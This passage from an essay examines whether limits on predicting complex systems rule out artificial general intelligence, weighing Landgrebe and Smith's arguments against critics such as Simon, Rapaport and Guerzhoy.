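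This usually failed in earlier models, and Trede and colleagues identify two causes they could fix. In real systems, a condition tends to affect only a few terms of the equations, but in the models it could affect nearly all of them. The small false effects that resulted did no harm within the training range but grew steadily outside it. Penalising unnecessary effects reduced this problem.

The models also used one number to control both where a steady state lies and how quickly the system returns to it. In the Lorenz system, the position changes roughly with the square root of the heating, while the speed of return depends on the heating directly, so one number cannot match both over a wide range of heating. The remedy was to give the model a separate number for each.

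With the penalty, models trained on the Lorenz system's steady states reproduced its chaotic behaviour well beyond the tipping point. Models without it did about equally well in the training range but failed at the transition. A second test used the Selkov system, a simple model of a chemical oscillation. Models with separate numbers could predict both where a steady state would give way to oscillation and where the steady state would return.

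The theory assumes that the condition p enters the equations in a simple way:

```
rate of change of x = f0(x) + p · f1(x)
```

Many standard models of epidemics, chemical reactions and populations have this form, and a change of variable can handle some others, such as those that depend on p². The remedies also rely on p affecting few terms. Trede and colleagues acknowledge that real systems may not meet these conditions.

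Another error remains in models that advance in fixed time steps. Suppose a population grows at rate p, and the model advances by 0.1 of a year at a time. The true growth factor per step is e^(0.1p), which is a curve, but this type of model can only follow a straight line in p:

| Growth rate p | True factor per step | Straight line 1 + 0.1p | Estimated error ½(0.1p)² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.105 | 1.100 | 0.005 |
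| 2 | 1.221 | 1.200 | 0.020 |
| 10 | 2.718 | 2.000 | 0.500 |

Trede and colleagues derive a general version of the estimate in the last column that needs only the trained model's parameters. Before any data from the new regime exist, a user can choose a tolerance and calculate how far to trust the model. With a tolerance of 0.02, the limit in this example is p = 2. The estimate covers only the largest part of this error, as the bottom row shows, and it assumes that the model has learned the straight-line part correctly. It can therefore warn that a forecast has gone too far, but a forecast within the limit may still be wrong.

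These forecasts also need the condition to have varied during training, because otherwise there is no trend to extend. Records of the island under many levels of rainfall might let a model predict what happens to the rabbits and foxes in an unprecedented drought, but they would contain no trend in the number of rats.

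## Do limits on prediction rule out general intelligence?

Landgrebe and Smith's main argument does not mention training data, so it would apply to every kind of computer program and not only to neural networks. In the foreword to their book, Landgrebe and Smith give it in steps that amount to the following:

1. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) requires technology with an intelligence at least comparable to that of people.
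2. The only way to build such technology is to emulate in software the human neurocognitive system, meaning the brain and nervous system as the source of thought and behaviour.
3. Emulating a system requires a mathematical model that can predict its behaviour.
4. Nobody can build such a model of a complex system.
5. The human neurocognitive system is a complex system.

If all five are true, AGI is impossible. Landgrebe and Smith base their argument on what mathematics can describe. They are materialists who think the brain obeys the laws of physics, so the argument does not rely on a soul or anything else non-physical.

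The answer depends largely on how good the model has to be. According to the philosopher Jonathan Simon in *Is Intelligence Non-Computational Dynamical Coupling?* (2024), Landgrebe and Smith require in their book a model that is "synoptic", so that an engineer could use it to build the system or emulate its behaviour, and "adequate", so that its errors do not matter for the purpose at hand. Adequacy therefore depends on the purpose. A weather model can be adequate for planning a picnic tomorrow but not one next month.

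### Seven properties of complex systems

Landgrebe and Smith identify complex systems by seven properties, which Simon (2023), in *Review of Landgrebe and Smith (2022)*, summarises:

- Evolutionary character: elements come and go, new kinds of element appear, and the system's boundaries shift.
- Element-dependent interactions: what an element does depends on what kind of thing it is, as with the different proteins in a cell. For planets, mass and velocity are enough.
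- Force overlay: several of the four fundamental forces of physics act together.
- Non-ergodicity: averages over the system's possible states do not reveal the path it will take.
- Drivenness: an outside source of energy keeps the system from settling into equilibrium.
- Context dependence: the line between the system and its environment keeps moving.
- Chaos: small differences at the start can become large ones later.

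In their 2024 reply to critics, Landgrebe and Smith wrote that any one of these properties is enough to make a system complex. If so, the claim that nobody can model complex systems is false. The Lorenz system is chaotic, but three equations describe it completely. The coin game in which most players lose is non-ergodic, but a textbook formula gives the exact odds. In 2026, Landgrebe and Smith answered that this game "does not generalise to real complex systems". They may be right, but then non-ergodicity alone is not what makes real systems hard to model.

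Simon reads the argument more generously, as covering only systems with all seven properties, so toy examples like these cannot refute it. The argument then depends on the brain having all seven. Simon accepts this for the sake of argument but questions whether the brain is chaotic, since some neuroscientists think healthy brains operate near the edge of chaos and not beyond it.

Rapaport sees a different problem. The book also describes complex systems as ones that nobody can model well enough for reliable use in technology, which he thinks is close to a definition. On that definition, the fourth step is automatically true, but calling the brain a complex system assumes what the argument was meant to establish.

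### Impossible, or impossible so far?

When Landgrebe and Smith say "impossible", they mainly mean mathematically impossible, and one of their examples is the halting problem. Turing proved this problem unsolvable by showing that a program that solved it would lead to a contradiction. Rapaport objects that Landgrebe and Smith offer no proof of this kind. Instead, they survey existing methods at length, each of which fails for some complex systems. That supports the claim that nobody now knows how to model such systems, but it doesn't show that modelling them is impossible.

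Landgrebe and Smith reply in the foreword that the missing mathematics would have to be a bigger advance than calculus, and that the physicists Richard Feynman and Werner Heisenberg thought it would never come. Rapaport calls this an appeal to authority. He says our hunter-gatherer ancestors could not have imagined calculus either, yet their descendants invented it. The book also lists three types of logic that a computer can handle, and Rapaport names three more, including one that researchers at his and Smith's university had studied for about 40 years. A missing logic has little to do with modelling the brain, but it illustrates how easily a list of known methods can leave something out.

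Landgrebe and Smith also compare AGI to a perpetual motion machine, which would violate well-tested laws of physics. Nobody has identified a law that AGI would violate, and human brains already show that a physical system can have general intelligence.

The 2026 paper makes a weaker claim than the book. It responds to the argument that a computer could simulate the brain because the brain is a finite physical system and a universal computer could simulate any such system, a principle the physicist David Deutsch proposed in 1985. Landgrebe and Smith answer that the principle is only a conjecture. They add that a simulation would need the right equations and the starting state of roughly 10^26 particles, as well as the surroundings with which the brain constantly exchanges energy and information. They claim that nobody can obtain these equations and measurements, a problem they call "in-practice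 unobtainability", but they say explicitly that they do not consider a complex system's behaviour uncomputable once its equations are known.

This is a good reason to doubt that anyone will copy a brain particle by particle. But it concerns what people can measure and work out, unlike the halting problem, where knowing everything about a program does not help.

Landgrebe and Smith also object that even a perfect simulation of one brain could not predict an open environment. That is true, but the brain can't predict one either. A simulated brain that coped with the world as well as the original would be an AGI by their own definition.

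### Performing the function without copying the brain

Rapaport mainly disagrees with the claim that emulating the brain is the only way to build an AGI. He distinguishes simulating a behaviour, which means getting the same results by any method, from emulating it, which means going through the same steps. Two programs can produce the same sorted list of names, for example, one by repeatedly swapping neighbours that are in the wrong order and the other by splitting the list in half, sorting each half and merging them. Rapaport thinks that most AI researchers want to reproduce the results of human thinking and don't mind if the steps are different. He quotes the computer scientist Edward Fredkin's remark that people can fly without understanding feathers.

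There is also no single standard brain to copy. People differ greatly in what they can do, so a machine would only have to get within the human range. Rapaport argues that an imperfect model might be enough for this, and that some imperfection may even be necessary, because any model a finite mind or machine can use has to leave out most of the world.

In 2024, Landgrebe and Smith answered that their argument does not depend on perfection. They hold that human mathematics is not good enough to model any complex system, including the brain of a parrot that finds food in a situation it has never met. When Rapaport asked what turbulence had to do with thinking, they pointed out that turbulence is common in the blood vessels that supply the brain.

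They are right that their premises do not mention perfection. But if a model only has to be adequate for its purpose, they must show that every possible model falls short of AGI, which they define as requiring only that a machine cope about as well as people do. Turbulence in the blood would be relevant if the content of a thought depended on the exact pattern of the flow, but that seems unlikely, since the pattern changes with every heartbeat and people can still finish a multiplication while it does.

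Landgrebe and Smith argue that the brain's abilities need the whole system, because drugs that disturb only part of it do harm. This is evidence about brains, but a machine may not need a counterpart to every part of the brain, just as an aeroplane can fly without feathers even though a bird can't.

Landgrebe and Smith have also conceded that partial models exist. In *Why machines do not understand* (2023), they wrote that machines can partially emulate the human mind and body, as a forecast partially emulates the weather. In 2026 they gave language models as an example of a partial model that computers can run perfectly well, since it captures mostly correct grammar. But they deny that any partial model could capture enough. The weather comparison is awkward for them, because forecasts are useful despite being partial.

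### One hurricane and hurricanes in general

Simon uses hurricanes to make a related point. Nobody can say a week ahead which houses a particular hurricane will hit, but meteorologists can generate artificial hurricanes that behave like real ones. Similarly, the brain might be too complex for anyone to build a program that makes every choice a particular person would make. But an AGI only has to be another system with human-level intelligence, not a copy of a particular person.

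He compares this to the drum machines of the 1980s, which could not reproduce the irregularities in a human drummer's timing but were still used to make music. To deny that the result was music, a sceptic would have to show that music depends on those irregularities. Landgrebe and Smith likewise have to show that human intelligence depends on the details a model leaves out. Their 2024 reply does not address the distinction between copying an individual and producing another example of the same type.

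### Can a simple system behave like a complex one?

The book contains a shorter argument that a computer could not model a complex system. Computers are what Landgrebe and Smith call logic systems, which have none of the seven properties. Whatever a computer runs is part of a logic system, and so, they argue, it is always a model of a logic system. Simon replies that this confuses a model with the thing it represents. (A map of a mountain can be flat.)

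His counterexample is the Game of Life, which takes place on a grid of cells that are either alive or dead. At each step, a live cell survives if it has two or three live neighbours, and a dead cell comes to life if it has exactly three. All other cells are dead at the next step. These rules produce shapes that travel, collide and form other shapes, and in general the only way to find out what a pattern will do is to run it. In his review, Simon adds that neural networks arguably have several of the seven properties during training. For example, their parameters keep changing, and training can get stuck in one of many possible solutions, which makes it non-ergodic.

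Landgrebe and Smith answered that a logic system can mimic some of the output of a complex system without being a complex system itself. Their example was Penrose tilings, patterns that never repeat although a few simple shapes and rules generate them. They said that ChatGPT's output resembles that of a human intelligence to some extent, but that this does not make ChatGPT a complex system.

The distinction is correct, but it does not support their conclusion. Under their definition, a machine is an AGI if it copes well enough, and whether it copes depends on what it does. One task they say no machine can do is silence a heckler with a witty reply. A machine that could do that and everything else on their list would meet the definition whether or not it was a complex system.

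### Coping without a forecast

In an earlier paper, Landgrebe and Smith seemed to Simon to argue that the brain is not a computer, because people cope with the many systems that no computer can model adequately, while a computer could cope with them only by modelling them. Simon objects that "cope" is ambiguous. If it means doing as well as someone with adequate models of the weather and the stock market, people don't cope, since they pack both suntan lotion and an umbrella, and most of them fail to beat the market. People do cope in the sense of muddling through with rules of thumb, but a computer might be able to do that too.

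James Watt's steam-engine governor illustrates how a system can cope with change without predicting it. The governor has two heavy balls on a spinning shaft that the engine turns. If the load drops and the engine speeds up, the balls swing outwards and partly close the steam valve, which slows the engine down again. The governor works without a forecast of the load because it responds to each change as it happens. However, it can only deal with changes in speed, so it would do nothing about a new kind of problem, such as a fire in the engine house.

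Landgrebe and Smith replied that the coping argument is Simon's, not theirs, and that he should fix the flaw they agree it has. (They also called its first premise false, which must be a slip, since that premise is their own view that nobody can adequately model some complex systems.) But in 2026 they wrote that the brain responds adequately to non-ergodic processes "without any preparation", and that this is what they mean by intelligence. So they do believe that people cope with systems that nobody can model, and they need a reason why a machine could not do the same.

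Ragnar Fjelland, a Norwegian philosopher of science who shares Landgrebe and Smith's conclusion, argued in *Why General Artificial Intelligence Will Not Be Realized* (2020) that much of what people know is tacit, meaning that they cannot put it into words, and that they acquire it by living in the world with a body and among other people. In his 2024 commentary on Landgrebe and Smith's book, he added that modern science is less free of metaphysics than scientists suppose. Landgrebe and Smith agree, and give as an example the assumption that mathematical models reveal what real things are like.

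Tacit knowledge is a serious obstacle for programs that follow hand-written rules, because nobody can write down how to recognise a face. It is less of an obstacle for neural networks, which learned to recognise faces from examples. Fjelland could still be right that some tacit knowledge comes only from living a human life. That would limit what data can teach, but it would not follow from the mathematics of complex systems.

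### Does building a system require predicting it?

Landgrebe and Smith answer that machines, unlike brains, can do only what a mathematical model specifies. In their 2024 reply, they wrote that engineers can build a device to meet given requirements only if they have a mathematical model that predicts its behaviour.

Engineers often build machines without a full mathematical model. Rapaport notes that Landgrebe and Smith's own examples of systems that resist full mathematical analysis include steam engines, which people built anyway. Answering two other critics in the same reply, Landgrebe and Smith concede that engineers need some way to test a machine, but not necessarily a mathematical one. They mention that there is no mathematical model of how friction slows a car's tyres. Car makers measure stopping distances on a track instead.

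Neural networks are an extreme case of building by test and correction. Engineers made translation programs by choosing a type of network and a way to score its output, then training the network, without deriving the program from a theory of how translators' brains work. Landgrebe himself wrote in 2022 that the design of such systems is "like alchemy", because engineers try different data and architectures until something works. He meant this as a criticism, but the method does produce working systems, which is a counterexample to the claim that building a system requires predicting it.

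Farmers used a similar method long before computers. They bred sheepdogs by mating the dogs that herded best, without any model of a dog's brain.

Landgrebe and Smith reply that the limits of modelling also apply to a trained network, because it is itself a huge mathematical model, even if no person wrote it. They are right that a network is a mathematical function, but they describe two different limits. The first is that nobody can write down the brain's equations or measure its particles. This is irrelevant to training, which uses neither the equations nor the measurements. The second is that no training process could find a function that behaves well enough in an open world.

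Landgrebe and Smith support the second claim in the 2026 paper by arguing that human life is non-ergodic, so the cases a system meets will differ from those it trained on, and a low error in training "provides no guarantee as to future performance". They conclude that nobody can adequately sample what human intelligence produces. This is the argument from the missing distribution again. The main argument was supposed to work without it, but depends on it when applied to trained networks. The lack of a guarantee is not enough to support the missing-distribution argument, because networks have sometimes succeeded on kinds of case that were absent from their training data, such as the tokens that switched roles in Li and Webb's experiment.

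Landgrebe and Smith predict that if testers keep producing new material and hold it back from training, machines will fail on "token sequences that are absent from their training material". Taken literally, this is already false, because machines have proved open conjectures, and those proofs were absent from their training material. If they mean sequences that contain new kinds of content, the prediction is more interesting, but someone would have to specify beforehand which kinds count as new.

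### Uses that no list contains

Andrea Roli, Johannes Jaeger and Stuart Kauffman gave a different argument for a limit on machines in *How Organisms Come to Know the World* (2022). Their argument concerns affordances, the opportunities for action that a thing offers to a particular creature. A screwdriver can turn screws, open a tin of paint, wedge a door, scratch a name into wood or, tied to a stick, spear a fish. Nobody can list all its uses, because new ones arise as people's goals and circumstances change. Nor can anyone deduce the new uses from the known ones. For example, the fact that an engine block makes a good paperweight does not imply that its sharp corners will crack a coconut.

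Roli and colleagues argue that organisms find such uses all the time, because they have goals of their own and need to stay alive. They argue that an algorithm can only search a space of possibilities that somebody defined for it, and that no amount of computing will let it find uses outside that space. They conclude that algorithms of the present kind cannot achieve AGI. Jaeger defended a similar view in *Artificial intelligence is algorithmic mimicry* (2023), arguing that artificial "agents" are not proper agents and never will be.

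One reply is that finding a use does not require a list of all uses. No list contains every English sentence, but anyone who knows the words and the grammar can produce a new one. Similarly, someone who knows that the engine block is hard, heavy and sharp at the corners, and that coconuts crack when something hard and sharp hits them, can work out that the block could crack a coconut. A machine that represents the relevant properties could do the same. Roli and colleagues would answer that the list of properties has no end either, and a use may depend on a property that nobody thought to include. This resembles the case of the rats that eat birds' eggs on an island whose records contain nothing about eggs.

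Psychologists have long tested creativity by asking people to think of unusual uses for everyday objects. Mika Koivisto and Simone Grassini (2023) gave this test to 256 people and three chatbots, with a rope, a box, a pencil and a candle as the objects. The chatbots' ideas scored higher on average than people's, though the best human ideas matched or exceeded theirs. The result is weaker than it looks, because web pages contain many unusual uses for pencils. Suggesting a use is also easier than noticing one while trying to repair something.

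An experiment at OpenAI is harder to explain by memory, and it shows that an algorithm can find a use for an object that its designers never listed. In 2019, Bowen Baker and colleagues trained simulated agents to play hide-and-seek with movable boxes and ramps. The hiders learned to build shelters from the boxes, and the seekers learned to climb over the walls with ramps. When the hiders began to lock the ramps in place, the seekers learned to climb onto a box and ride it to the shelter, which the researchers had not known their simulator allowed.

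Roli and colleagues could correctly reply that the simulator's rules fixed every possible use in advance, but the laws of physics may do the same for coconuts and engine blocks. The researchers had no list of the uses, and the agents did not need one. The argument would be stronger against a robot whose sensors and movements were too limited to discover a use. For example, a robot without a sense of touch might never find out that a surface is slippery. People have similar limits, since they cannot see the ultraviolet patterns that bees find on flowers.

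The point about goals is separate. A machine can look for new ways to open coconuts because somebody asked it to, even if only something that needs to stay alive will care about finding food. Without goals of its own, the machine may not be a "proper agent", but it could still be extremely good at solving other people's problems.

### Is human-like behaviour too hard to learn?

Iris van Rooij and colleagues (2024), in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, claimed to prove that nobody could create human-like intelligence by machine learning in a reasonable amount of time. Their proof does not depend on complex systems or a changing distribution. They imagine an engineer, Dr Ingenia, who works in ideal conditions. She can use any learning method and draw as many examples as she likes of situations paired with the ways in which people behave in them. Her task is to find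 a program, no longer than some given limit, such that:

```
probability that its behaviour is human-like  ≥  chance + a small margin
```

This is a very low standard, because the program only has to do slightly better than one that chooses its behaviour at random. Van Rooij and colleagues nevertheless argue that the task is intractable, which means that the time it takes grows so quickly with the size of the situations that no realistic computer could keep up. In outline, the proof goes like this:

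1. Suppose that Dr Ingenia has a fast method that works for any source of examples.
2. Give her an unknown source of one of two kinds. Either some short program reproduces its examples perfectly, or no short program does noticeably better than chance.
3. Let her apply her method to examples from the source, then test the resulting program on new ones.
4. If the program beats chance, the source is of the first kind. If not, it is of the second.

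Her method would therefore be a fast way to tell the two kinds of source apart. But complexity theorists have shown that this problem is NP-hard, which means that a fast solution to it would also provide fast solutions to thousands of other problems in scheduling, routing and logic. Nobody has found a fast solution to any of these problems, and most experts believe that none exists. Van Rooij and colleagues conclude from this that Dr Ingenia cannot have a fast method.

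In *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that Achieving AGI Using Machine Learning is Intractable* (2024), Michael Guerzhoy, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto, objected to the words "any source of examples". He noted that the proof lets the examples come from an arbitrary distribution, but Dr Ingenia only has to learn from one source, human behaviour. A method could fail on some strange sources and still succeed on this one.

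Ciphers show how strange a hard-to-predict source can be. Suppose each situation is a string of letters, and the correct behaviour is to write down the first letter of its encryption under a secret key. A short program containing the key gets every answer right, but without the key the answers look random. Anyone who could learn to predict them from examples would be a long way towards breaking the cipher. Human behaviour differs in that similar situations tend to lead to similar behaviour. For example, people mostly answer "How are you?" in one of a few ways.

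The proof also uses no facts about people. The same steps would prove that no fast method can learn to name handwritten digits from every possible source of examples, yet neural networks have been reading postcodes since the 1990s. The proof therefore doesn't rule out learning human-like behaviour from a particular source, just as the no-free-lunch theorems don't rule out working spam filters.

Guerzhoy sees two obstacles to repairing the proof. It would have to define "human-like" precisely enough to describe the distribution of human behaviour, and it would have to account for each learning method's inductive bias, which makes some sources easier for that method to learn than others. Language models already predict the next word of ordinary text far better than chance, which suggests that human behaviour is one of the easier sources, at least over short stretches. But such successes can't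 refute a claim about how the difficulty grows with size, and predicting the next word is much easier than behaving like a person for a whole afternoon. Guerzhoy's objection therefore removes the proof that human-like behaviour is too hard to learn, but leaves open whether it is.

### Limits that people share

Several limits on prediction hold for people as well as for every machine. Neither can predict whether it will rain on a particular street at three o'clock a month from now, and neither has a general method for solving the halting problem. A machine with these limits could still do everything a person can.

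Some philosophers think that people escape at least one of these limits. J. R. Lucas and later the physicist Roger Penrose argued that for every consistent formal system of a certain strength, people can recognise the truth of a statement that the system cannot prove. If so, no such system could match the human mind. Simon notes that the argument depends on the doubtful premise that people can do this for every such system. To know that the statement is true, a person must know that the system is consistent, and for a very complicated system there may be no way to tell. Landgrebe and Smith's argument does not depend on Lucas and Penrose's, so it gets no support from it even if Lucas and Penrose are right.

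The shared limits are more of a problem for predictions about machines that vastly exceed people. If small events can completely change the course of a country's politics, an AI system could not plan that course decades ahead, however much computing power it had. But people can easily overestimate how soon such limits apply. Simon mentions that NASA changed the path of an asteroid 160 metres across and seven million miles away, although no general formula exists for the motion of three or more bodies under gravity. Rapaport questions whether even a machine more intelligent than any person would need a perfect model of the world, but he says that if it did, that would count against the idea of such a machine.

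Landgrebe and Smith are right to insist that nobody can certify in advance that a learned system will handle a kind of situation its designers never thought of. The same is true of a newly qualified doctor, who is examined on known diseases but may one day meet a patient with a new one. However, hospitals have long experience of how doctors go wrong, and they know that a puzzled doctor will usually ask a colleague. They have much less experience of how a learned system goes wrong, and its confidence may not fall when it meets something new.
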